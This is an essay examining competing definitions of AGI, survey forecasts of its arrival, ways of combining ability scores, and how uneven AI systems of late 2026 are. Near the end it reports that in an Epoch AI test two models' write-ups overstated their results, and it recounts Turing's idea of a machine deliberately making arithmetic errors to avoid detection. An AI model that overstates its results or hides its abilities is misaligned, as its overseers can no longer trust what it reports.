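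They expect progress to come from self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and from world models, which let a system predict the results of its actions before acting. They don't require any particular design, and think SAI will probably need several kinds of model working together. LeCun has since said that current language models aren't intelligent, because real intelligence shows when someone solves a new problem without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. He presumably means training on that particular kind of problem, since the world models his own paper recommends also depend on a great deal of earlier learning.

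Goldfeder and colleagues say that a good definition must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. They reject universal intelligence as infeasible because no finite system could be strong in all computable environments. They reject Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which uses a well-educated adult as the standard, as inconsistent because it calls a human range of abilities general. They reject OpenAI's definition as impossible to assess because the list of tasks to test would keep growing. Their own proposal has trouble with all three criteria.

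**Feasible.** Goldfeder and colleagues say that SAI avoids the problem of finite resources because a system only has to learn tasks, not be able to do them all at once. This helps with storage, since one model doesn't have to hold every skill. It doesn't help with No Free Lunch, because that theorem applies to learners too, as the breakfast example shows. SAI avoids the theorem only because it is limited to human tasks and useful ones, and any definition of AGI limited to human tasks avoids it in the same way. A smaller problem is that no system can exceed humans at tasks they already do perfectly, such as never losing at noughts and crosses.

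The term SAI avoids the charge of misusing the word "general" by leaving it out. But a system that could learn every human task and many others would have a broader range than most definitions of AGI require, which is strange for a proposal that AI should "embrace specialization". The paper also defines SAI in two ways. The abstract requires SAI to exceed humans at anything *important* that we can do, but the later definition covers *any* task humans can do, which would require an SAI to be able to learn even to balance spoons better than the best person in the world.

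**Assessable.** Learning speed is easy to measure on one task, but the paper doesn't specify which tasks to use, what level the system has to reach, or whether to measure speed in hours, examples or computing power. A developer could also make a system look like a fast learner by training it beforehand on something very similar, which is why Chollet's formula accounts for prior knowledge. Overall speed also depends on how much weight each task gets. Suppose system A learns bookkeeping in 1 hour and plumbing in 99, while system B takes 40 hours for each. If the tasks are weighted equally, B is faster, with an average of 40 hours against A's 50. If bookkeeping gets three-quarters of the weight, A's average falls to 25.5 hours and A is faster.

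Goldfeder and colleagues admit they haven't defined which tasks are useful. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards but leave the choice to others, because they think it makes little difference to their argument. But the choice greatly affects what counts as an SAI. Designing a more addictive slot machine has economic value, though few people would agree that it is important. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries with almost no practical use in mind, and primes now help secure online payments.

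"Important" is less well defined than "human" because whether a task is important depends partly on what people value, while whether some person can do it is a question of fact, even if it is sometimes hard to answer. The advantage of "important" is that it can include tasks that nobody can do yet.

### Generality relative to a mix of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that every claim about general intelligence depends on a choice of tasks and of how much each one counts. He writes such a claim as:

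AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

This means that the system A is an AGI relative to a set of tasks (T), the probability of meeting each task (μ), a score for how well the system does (Π), and its budget of computing power, memory, time and other resources (B). Without these, Majumdar says, the statement "A is an AGI" is undefined rather than false.

He then lists nine conditions that an AGI must meet. It must do well on most tasks in the mix, learn during a task, benefit from earlier tasks, combine skills and cope with small changes. It must also pursue broad goals, gain from using tools, judge accurately how likely it is to succeed, and rarely break its constraints. Oddly, a system that already had a perfect score without tools wouldn't count as an AGI, because it couldn't gain from using them.

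The condition for breadth is the most important one here:

P(Π ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

θ is the pass mark for a task and δ is the share of tasks that the system may fail. If δ is 10%, the system has to pass at least 90% of tasks drawn from the mix.

Majumdar's first theorem is that the same system can be an AGI under one mix of tasks and not under another. His proof compares two single-task mixes, one with a task the system does well and one with a task it does badly. The proof is valid but not very informative, since nobody would call success at a single task breadth. But the conclusion also holds for more realistic mixes. Suppose a chatbot passes 98% of office tasks and 5% of physical ones. If 95% of the tasks are office work, it passes about 93% overall and meets the condition. If half are physical, it passes about 52% and fails.

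He also proves that changing the mix can make a system lose its status if it fails any task. He calls the necessary change "arbitrarily small", but when some failures are allowed, his theorem supports this only for a system exactly at the limit. If δ is 10%, a system that passes everything in the original mix keeps its status until more than 10% of the mix is tasks it fails. The chatbot, which already fails almost 7% in the office-heavy mix, would lose its status after a change of about 4%.

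Several of the other results are weaker than they sound:

- **Transfer:** Majumdar limits how much a system's average score on the tasks it learned from can differ from its expected score on new tasks. The limit is smaller when the system has absorbed less information about the particular tasks it practised on. He concludes that results from such a system are poor evidence of broad transfer, but a smaller gap makes them better evidence.
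- **All possible mixes:** He shows that a system's lowest average under any mix equals its score on its worst task. But a system that passed every task on a finite list would then have a passing average under every mix of them. Someone who requires success at the whole list has to defend the list, but doesn't need to choose a mix.
- **Robustness:** He argues that no system can be robust if some change lowers its score on even a few tasks. The proof works only if the tolerance for failures is zero. With a tolerance of 5%, a change that harms 1% of tasks would be acceptable.

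Majumdar claims that no program can reliably decide which systems are AGIs, so an AI couldn't certify itself or its successors. He relies on Rice's theorem, which says that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial kind of behaviour. The theorem depends on programs that may run forever, because an observer can never be sure what they will eventually do. But Majumdar's systems have limited time and computing power. If the list of tasks is also finite, someone could in principle run a system on all of them until it reached those limits, and then calculate the result. This might take far too long in practice, but Rice's theorem isn't about how long a method takes. Even where the theorem applies, it only rules out a method that works for every program, so it might still be possible to prove that a particular system is an AGI.

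Majumdar's basic point holds despite these problems. Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine, OpenAI has to choose whose work counts, and Goldfeder and colleagues have to choose which tasks are important, and each choice is partly a choice of a mix of tasks. But he goes too far when he says that forecasts of AGI lack formal meaning unless they specify a mix. "She is a good driver" also depends on the roads, the weather and the car, and people understand it because they assume ordinary conditions. Some comparisons don't even need that assumption, because a system that does better than another at every task under discussion also does better on average, whatever the mix.

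## What "everything a human can do" could mean

Majumdar argues that defining AGI as AI that can do everything a human can do doesn't settle which tasks count or how well a system must do them. People differ in talent, culture, schooling and the tools they use, so he considers "human-level" a sociological comparison, not a definition. Most people who say "everything a human can do" still have something in mind, and what they mean depends mainly on which humans they compare the machine with and which human activities they count.

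### Which human

Legg, who proposed the name AGI and is now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, uses both a low human standard and a high one. In the Google DeepMind podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he defines minimal AGI as an AI that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He defines full AGI as one that can achieve anything human minds can, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. He calls anything far beyond that superintelligence, a term he has tried several times to define without being happy with the result.

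Legg sets the minimum at what is typical for people because an AI could meet a lower standard and still fail at things we expect of ordinary people. If the standard were much higher, many people would fail it, although we think people have general intelligence. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. The formula he published with Hutter in 2007 doesn't refer to humans, so he has moved a long way towards the ordinary meaning of the term.

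A typical person may be unable to do some of the things that most people can do. Suppose a test has 100 mental tasks, and nine in ten adults can do each one. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the others, only about one adult in 38,000 could do all 100. Human abilities are correlated, so the real proportion would be higher, but many people would still fail at least one task, perhaps reading a map or remembering faces.

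Legg's proposed test is demanding in this way. He would give an AI a large set of tasks for which testers know how well people typically do, and failing any one of them would rule it out. If it passed, a team would spend a month or two looking for any mental task that people can typically do and the AI can't. A machine that passed both stages would have fewer gaps in its abilities than almost any of the people whose performance set the standard.

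Other standards are higher. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a well-educated adult. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey in which an AGI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Legg's full AGI requires the abilities of the best person in each field, and Hassabis has similarly asked for all the cognitive capabilities humans have.

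No individual comes close to meeting the expert standards. If talents were unrelated, only one person in 10 billion would be in the top tenth at ten different things, and there are about 8 billion people. Talents are somewhat correlated, but expertise also takes years to acquire. A surgeon who has trained for a decade would have to start again to become a leading lawyer, and then again to become a concert violinist.

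Comparing a machine with all people together is even more demanding, because groups can do things that no member could do alone, such as building a Boeing 747 or writing the full Oxford English Dictionary. If "a human" means humanity, an AGI has to be able to do both.

### Whether copying justifies a higher standard

Chen and colleagues complain that critics expect machines to do things no person can. Critics could reply that machines are easy to copy. A company that needs 1,000 human translators has to find 1,000 people, but it can run 1,000 copies of one good translation model. It may therefore seem fairer to compare the model with a whole workforce than with one person.

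This is a good reply if the question is how AI will affect employment. It is weaker as an argument about intelligence, because copying a system doesn't make it broader. If a hospital could make 1,000 copies of its best surgeon, it would have plenty of surgeons, but none of them would know accountancy. The copies could each learn a different profession, which would make the team broader, but each member would still be a specialist.

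A better reason to expect more of machines is that their training has fewer limits. A language model can take in more text in a few months than a person could read in many lifetimes, so the lack of time that stops a surgeon from also becoming a lawyer hardly limits it. It is therefore reasonable to hope that one machine will match experts in many fields. But this doesn't show that a machine with the abilities of one ordinary person would lack general intelligence, since the ordinary person has it.

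### Which activities count

Legg and Hassabis count only mental tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute counts a smaller set, non-physical tasks in non-physical jobs. A surgeon's decision about where to cut is a mental task, but it falls outside the institute's definition because surgery is a physical job. A father's decision about how strict to be with his teenager also falls outside it, because parenting is not a paid job.

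Some things people do depend on being a person. A machine might weigh evidence better than any juror and still be ineligible for a jury. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers when machines would outperform human workers, but told them to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member.

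This exclusion is sensible, but it is hard to say how far it extends. Suppose some patients confide in a therapist only because they believe she has felt grief herself, and they recover faster as a result. Her being human could be an advantage that the comparison should ignore, or it could be part of what makes her good at her job.

Alan Turing considered a wider range of activities in his 1950 paper introducing the imitation game. He listed 16 things people said no machine would ever do, including being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new. He thought people believed this because every machine they had seen was ugly and built for one narrow purpose, and they assumed all machines had to be like that.

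He answered several of the items separately:

- **Making mistakes:** A machine playing the imitation game would put errors into its arithmetic on purpose, because perfect answers would give it away. A machine that draws conclusions from experience will also sometimes draw wrong ones.
- **Thinking about itself:** A machine solving an equation has the equation as its subject matter. In the same sense, a machine that helps to write its own programs or predicts the effects of changing its own structure has itself as its subject matter.
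- **Behaving in varied ways:** Turing thought this complaint amounted to saying that machines couldn't store much. Until shortly before 1950, few could store even 1,000 digits.
- **Doing something new:** He asked who could be sure that their own original work hadn't grown from what teachers had planted. He added that machines often surprised him.

Turing's answer about varied behaviour was too simple. A computer with a huge disk full of chess openings can still only play chess, so breadth requires more than storage. Later in the paper he suggested building a program like a child's mind and educating it, which is much closer to how today's systems became broad. The Navier–Stokes proof supports his answer about novelty.

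Enjoying strawberries and cream raises a different problem, because it isn't a task. Turing said that someone might be able to make a machine enjoy them, but that trying would be idiotic. He thought the inability mattered only because it contributed to other inabilities, such as the difficulty a person and a machine would have being friends the way two people can.

In a definition of AGI, it is useful to count experiences only when they affect what a machine can do. A cook needs to know whether the sauce has too much salt, and a machine with a chemical sensor might find that out without enjoying anything. If no machine could cook well without enjoying food, a test of cooking would reveal that. Someone who thinks AGI must have experiences regardless of what they help it do needs a separate test for them, and researchers have not agreed on one.

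### The coffee test

Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever manage to make coffee (Gunz, 2026, *The robot coffee test*). His prediction became a test in which a robot has to enter a house it has never seen, find the kitchen, work out which tools and ingredients it needs, and make the coffee. Most adults could do this, even though the location of the mugs and the buttons on the coffee machine vary from house to house.

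Robots have managed parts of Wozniak's test. The University of Edinburgh's *Informatics PhD student develops an AI powered coffee making robot* (2025) describes a research robot that prepares coffee in a busy kitchen, where people and objects move around, unlike in a factory. The test also requires finding the kitchen and coping with whatever is in it.

Limited evidence suggests that robots in 2026 could not yet do general housework. In April, Michigan Public's *'Self-aware' robots can learn complex tasks by watching humans* (2026) called teaching robots jobs such as doing the laundry or cooking dinner "an elusive goal". According to an undated question on the prediction market Manifold, no robot had passed the coffee test, and traders gave a 56% chance that one would before 2029.

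The coffee test measures more than physical skill. *Can Claude teach me to make coffee* describes a December 2025 trial in which a person acted as the robot's body and followed instructions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. By the writer's count, Claude made three mistakes that it couldn't recover from without human help, in a job that would take an experienced person about seven minutes. At that rate, Claude would have about a 5% chance of finishing the job without such a mistake.

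The person's hands worked, so Claude was failing at the mental part of the task. This was a single informal trial of a model now several generations old, but it shows how to separate the two readings. People who count only mental abilities could test an AI by having it direct a person, much as Stephen Hawking could have told a visitor how to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Those who also count physical abilities should require the AI to do the task with a robot.

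### "All", "almost all" and "most"

Definitions also differ in how much of the chosen set a system must cover. Hassabis requires all human cognitive capabilities, and Grace and colleagues asked about every task. Chen and colleagues start from a common definition that requires a system to do nearly every cognitive task. The OpenAI Charter requires only most economically valuable work.

On a list of 1,000 equally important tasks, "all" allows no failures, "at least 90%" allows 100, and "most" allows 499. A system could therefore fail almost half the tasks and still satisfy the Charter's wording.

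It also matters what "every" applies to. The Forecasting Research Institute requires success at 90% or more of the tasks in *every* non-physical occupation. An AI that could do all the work in nine out of ten occupations and none in the tenth would not qualify, even though it might cover 90% of tasks overall.

The institute's own article also shows how easily these standards can shift within one document. Its main text uses the 90th-percentile professional and 90% of tasks in each occupation, but a footnote says that AGI arrives when a commercial system beats the best human performance at the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Beating the best person alive is much harder than beating nine professionals in ten, and a system could manage the vast majority of tasks overall while failing at whole occupations.

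### How the wording changed a forecast by 69 years

Grace and colleagues have the best evidence of how much such differences matter. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues in the previous year. They asked 1,714 of them when they expected high-level machine intelligence, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked 774 when they expected full automation of labour, defined as the point when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

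Each respondent gave three time spans, each with a probability, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2047 for every task but not until 2116 for every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the 2047 figure a median, but it comes from averaging everyone's probabilities.

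*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had already reported such a gap in the 2016 survey, which had 352 respondents. The table shows the year in which each survey's averaged forecast reached 50%, using figures from the 2025 journal version of the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
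| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The order is puzzling because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. Full automation of labour could come earlier, because people do many tasks that belong to no occupation, but it is hard to see how it could come decades later. Different people answered the two questions, so this result could arise without anyone contradicting themselves.

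Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers to the two questions differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Some may also have ignored the instructions and predicted when employers would actually use the machines.

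Another suggestion is that people picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. Respondents would then have taken "every task" to mean something like "every task at a desk". This is plausible, but the jobs they expected to be automated last don't support it very well. These AI researchers most often named computer and mathematical work, which is similar to their own (91 answers), followed by science (77) and healthcare (56).

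The forecasts for individual tasks are odd in a similar way. In the averaged forecast, machines had an even chance of doing every task within 24 years, but they reached an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, only within 27 years. If solving such problems is one of the tasks that human workers do, machines can't do every task before they can do this one. Respondents may have left it out because nobody had yet solved those problems. That would be another reading of "everything a human can do", one that covers only what humans have already done. AI solved one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, less than three years after the survey.

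Even the form of the question affected the forecasts. The forecast for every task reached 50% after 17 years when Grace and colleagues named a probability and asked for a date, but after 34 years when they named a date and asked for a probability.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined how statistical choices affect the survey's results. The raw answers also show the gap between tasks and occupations. Among respondents asked when there would be an even chance of automation, the median answer was 20 years for every task and 70 years for every occupation. Adamczewski also found that the task forecast had received far more coverage than the occupation forecast, which made researchers seem to expect full automation sooner than many of them did.

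Adamczewski combined the two questions and made some changes to the statistics, which gives an even chance by 2073. Combining them makes it harder to quote only the convenient half of the survey. But if the two groups were imagining different machines, 2073 isn't a forecast for either machine. He is only moderately confident that combining the questions is an improvement.

An older survey suggests that respondents may not pay much attention to exact definitions. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) also asked experts about "high-level machine intelligence", but defined it as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it an even chance by 2040–2050, about the same as the 2047 forecast for a machine that does *every* task *better* than human workers. The much stricter standard should have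 produced a later date, although experts may have become more optimistic in the ten years between the surveys.

### What later forecasts found

AI Impacts repeated the Grace survey in 2024, according to its *FAQ*, which still listed the results as coming soon in October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a survey in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

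This question leaves out physical work, yet its date is slightly later than 2047, the date forecast in 2023 for every task. If experts saw physical work as the main obstacle, excluding it should have produced an earlier date. But the institute surveyed different people, and it asked when a majority of them would agree that AGI exists, which could be well after AGI is built.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, uses a set of separate tests. According to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a general AI system must:

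- pass a well-designed Turing test;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions, using robotic hands;
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a set of exam questions that Hendrycks developed with other colleagues;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try.

Current language models are strongest at exam questions and programming, so the forecast probably depends heavily on the toy car task. A system that could prove any theorem but couldn't assemble the car would not count.

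In mid-March 2026, before the year's strongest models came out, the site's estimate for this system was September 2032. An earlier page, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), showed June 2033 for the same system and November 2027 for one that is only "weakly general". The site's forecasts for AGI therefore differed by more than five years depending on the definition.

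Narrower milestones can have earlier forecast dates even when the standard is very high. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They roughly mean the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. This standard requires expert performance in only one occupation.

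These forecasts are better evidence of how wording affects predictions than of when AGI will come. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little. Even if forecasts are too late under every definition, they can still show that the predicted date shifts by decades depending on the definition used.

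### Six readings applied to the systems of late 2026

The table applies six readings to the best AI systems of late 2026. Developers haven't tested their newest models on everything, so some of the evidence comes from older ones. If an older model could do a task, its successors almost certainly can too. An older model's failure is weaker evidence, because a newer model may succeed at the same task.

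| What the system must do | Met? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Most mental tasks that people can set in writing, as well as a typical adult | Yes | By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had equalled or beaten professionals on 74% of the office tasks in GDPval, and professionals are better at their own work than typical adults. |
| All mental tasks that people can typically do (Legg's minimal AGI) | Probably not | In December 2025 Legg said that AI was still weak at learning over long periods and at reasoning about pictures. Newer models rely on notes to remember what they learn, and GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer. |
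| At least 90% of the tasks in every non-physical occupation, better than nine professionals in ten (Forecasting Research Institute) | No | In July 2026 the best agent completed 16.1% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard. Stronger models have come out since, but they would need an enormous improvement. |
| Everything the best human minds can do (Legg's full AGI) | No | AI has reached this level in parts of mathematics, as the Navier–Stokes proof shows. But full AGI includes everything in minimal AGI, so a system that falls short of minimal AGI can't qualify. |
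| Every task, mental or physical, better and more cheaply than human workers (Grace and colleagues) | No | Robots were still struggling to learn ordinary housework in 2026, and AI had not yet matched people at all desk work either. |
| Everything people do and experience, including enjoying strawberries and cream | Unknown | Researchers have no agreed test for whether a machine enjoys anything. |

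## Whether one missing ability disqualifies a system

In 2025 GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. The zero is enough to disqualify it for someone who thinks an AGI must match every human ability, but someone who cares about overall breadth would also consider its other scores. These two people can disagree about how to combine the scores even if they accept all of them.

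### From the average to the weakest score

One formula, the power mean, covers many of the options:

M_p = ((1/n) Σ xᵢ^p)^(1/p)

The x's are a system's n scores, each between 0 and 1. The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results and raises that average to the power 1/p. The lower p is, the more a low score pulls down the result. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, so an extra 0.1 in mathematics makes up for 0.1 less in memory. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. As p approaches minus infinity, it gives the lowest score. Requiring an AGI to match every human ability means setting a pass mark for that lowest score.

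GPT-5 scored 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3 in the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues adapted from human tests. For p = 0.5, the square roots of these scores average about 0.70, which squares to 0.49. The table compares GPT-5 with two imaginary systems, one that scores 60% in every domain and one that scores 100% in nine domains and zero in the other.

| Rule | GPT-5 | 60% everywhere | Nine perfect scores and a zero |
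|---|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 57% | 60% | 90% |
| p = 0.5 | 49% | 60% | 81% |
| p = 0.2 | 35% | 60% | 59% |
| Geometric mean (p near 0) | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Minimum | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The system with the zero is far ahead on the ordinary average, but the even system overtakes it once p falls below about 0.21.

All these rules give 100% only to a system that scores 100% in everything. Hendrycks and colleagues say that only a score of 100% signifies AGI, so their definition requires every ability on their list. Averaging affects only how close a system below 100% seems to be. Even an average can be strict near the top. A system that scores 95%, the level in Khoja and Hiscott's forecast, has lost only five points, so it must have at least half marks in every domain.

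### Averaging over the rules

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, the AI researcher Fares Fourati avoids choosing a single p. He calculates the power mean for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results, so that a system does well only if it does well under both lenient and strict rules. GPT-4 gets 7% on this measure and GPT-5 gets 24%, compared with 27% and 58% on the ordinary average. (His average for GPT-5 is a point above the published one.)

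He also simulated a future model identical to GPT-5 except for a 30% score on memory storage. The ordinary average would rise by only three points, but the geometric mean would go from 0% to about 54%. A developer who wanted to raise the strict score would gain far more from fixing the worst weakness than from improving anything else.

The zero also causes a technical problem, because a single zero makes the exact power mean zero whenever p is 0 or less. Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one in a million, so his geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16% rather than 0%. With a floor of one in a thousand it would be about 31%, and with one in a trillion about 4%. No memory test could distinguish between these floors, so that part of the score reflects the choice of floor more than GPT-5's abilities.

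As evidence for the coherence measure, Fourati points out that GPT-5's score of 24% is closer to its results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles than its average is. Two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18% on those puzzles. This is weak support, because the percentages are on different scales and GPT-5's results wouldn't have matched if the puzzles had been easier. The newest models score above 95% on ARC-AGI-2, which doesn't require remembering anything from one day to the next. But a system that scored zero for memory storage couldn't get much more than a third on the coherence measure, even with perfect scores in the other nine domains.

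Fourati then applied the method to 17 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science and other subjects. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 67%, only about five points below its ordinary average. None of these benchmarks measures whether a model can store new memories over days, so the score doesn't show whether Gemini 3 Pro shared GPT-5's main weakness. Fourati recognises this limit and says the tests have to cover all the essential abilities before any total can measure progress towards AGI.

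In the same data, GPT-5.1 averaged 58% on the 17 benchmarks, but its power mean at p = −1 was only about 11%. Most of that drop came from a score of 1% on a set of very hard math contest problems, which hardly any adults could solve either. A strict rule makes sense only if a low score means doing badly compared with people, and a percentage of correct answers doesn't measure that.

### Should the weakest ability decide?

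Fourati argues that abilities depend on one another. People need working memory to reason and long-term memory to learn, so a severe weakness in one ability holds back the others. An accountant who forgot each day's work overnight could still explain a tax rule, but she would have to be told every morning who her clients were, and she would never learn from last year's mistakes.

One difficulty with this argument is that a real dependence should already show up in the other scores. If mathematics requires lasting memory, a system without it should do badly at mathematics, and an ordinary average would reflect that. GPT-5 didn't do badly, because it learned its mathematics in training. Penalising it again for a dependence that holds in people but not in the model seems unfair. Fourati's best reply is that short tests hide the problem. The accountant could pass an exam that takes an hour or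 two, but her memory would fail her in work that builds up over weeks.

People with amnesia are a counterexample to the rule that any missing ability disqualifies a system. Henry Molaison, the best-known case, could no longer form lasting memories of new events after brain surgery in 1953, and he needed care for the rest of his life, but his measured IQ stayed above average. Most people would say he was intelligent but severely disabled, which suggests that lacking an ability can greatly limit what someone can do without making them unintelligent. Molaison grew up with a functioning memory, so his case doesn't show that a mind could become intelligent without one. But language models also acquire most of their knowledge before losing the ability to store more, so they resemble him in this respect.

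A blind mathematician would score zero on recognising images, and a minimum rule, which takes the lowest of the ten domain scores as the total, would give her zero overall. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind and not its sensors, but their list includes seeing and hearing. They could reply that their tasks test what a mind does with images once it has them. This is reasonable for an AI with a working camera, but a human test-taker can still get a zero for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

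Tools can also substitute for a missing ability. A blind person can use a screen reader, and few people would say that it creates an illusion of literacy. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of the notes and web searches that language models use to make up for poor memory. The two cases differ partly in how well the substitute works. A screen reader conveys nearly everything on the page, while a notebook helps only if its owner writes down the right things and realises when to look them up.

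These cases suggest that no single p suits every ability. A system that lost its musical judgement could still do nearly everything else, while one that couldn't reason at all would have little use for its other skills, yet a power mean with equal weights treats the two losses the same.

The strictest rules are also very sensitive to how the list divides the mind. Suppose we merged GPT-5's two memory domains, storage (0%) and retrieval (40%), into one domain with a score of 20%. Its ordinary average would rise slightly, from 57% to 61%, but its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 54% without any change in GPT-5 itself. Dividing the list more finely has the opposite effect. If "playing the violin" or "reading Finnish" were a separate domain, most adults would score zero on it.

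### Pass marks and permitted gaps

A definition can also set a pass mark for each ability and specify how many failures it allows. In 2023 a group of researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a framework called *Levels of AGI*, which, as AGI Society notes, grades performance separately from breadth. It has five levels of performance above "no AI":

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
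| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The researchers used these levels to rate narrow and general systems separately, classing AlphaFold as superhuman narrow AI and ChatGPT as emerging general AI. A general system can be far better at some tasks than its overall level suggests. The researchers thought that "competent" general AI came closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and that no public system had reached that level as of 2023.

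To be rated general, a system has to perform at the relevant level on a wide range of mental tasks. The framework leaves open what proportion of tasks is enough and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. Making a core set of tasks compulsory would be a sensible compromise, because a system could then be rated general without musical ability but not without the ability to learn.

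In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage set the threshold for their test of generality at eight or more of ten tasks. The test comes from a bet they made in December 2024 about whether AI would reach that threshold by the end of 2027. If it does, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses, and if it doesn't, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

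| Difficulty | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer searching questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; master the basics of a new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

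The rule allows any two failures, but it is much harder to meet than it sounds. The first two rows contain only six tasks, so a system must pass at least two from the last row. An ordinary adult would probably manage about four tasks. The Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes proofs strengthen the case that AI can meet the standard for discoveries, but the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and how much people helped with the proofs.

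Marcus and Brundage also say that ten completely separate systems shouldn't do the tasks, which prevents a company from winning with ten narrow programs. They allow some tailoring, up to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, since people also study before writing a screenplay. The list includes no physical tasks, and none of the ten directly tests whether a system remembers what it learned last month. A system that scored zero for memory storage, as GPT-5 did, could in principle win the bet, because the outcome depends only on doing eight of the ten listed tasks.

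### How uneven the systems of late 2026 are

Researchers call a system's profile jagged when it is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. The best systems of late 2026 are extremely jagged. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1859. A month earlier, Epoch AI had reported on a test of whether two models could invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently devised, which neither model had seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the models' write-ups overstated their results.

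These results come from different systems, so they don't show what any single system can do. Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's task but didn't fully solve it, even though they already had information about the human method.

A likely reason for the contrast is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for success, works well when a computer can check the answer immediately, as it often can in mathematics and programming. It is harder to use when success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm. Researchers can measure the gain from a new training method, but testing each idea requires an expensive experiment.

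METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar pattern in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though this result is less clear-cut because experts often disagree about how good a philosophical argument is.

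Google DeepMind's March 2026 profile divides thinking into ten parts, including attention, learning, self-monitoring and social understanding. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that DeepMind concluded leading models exceeded most people at mathematics, remembering facts and recognising patterns, but were behind ordinary people at learning from new experience, keeping track of long conversations and reading social situations. The weakness in learning matches GPT-5's score of zero, although the two lists divide up the mind differently. DeepMind also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five parts whose existing tests it considered least adequate, so some of the weak spots on its profile are also the hardest to measure.

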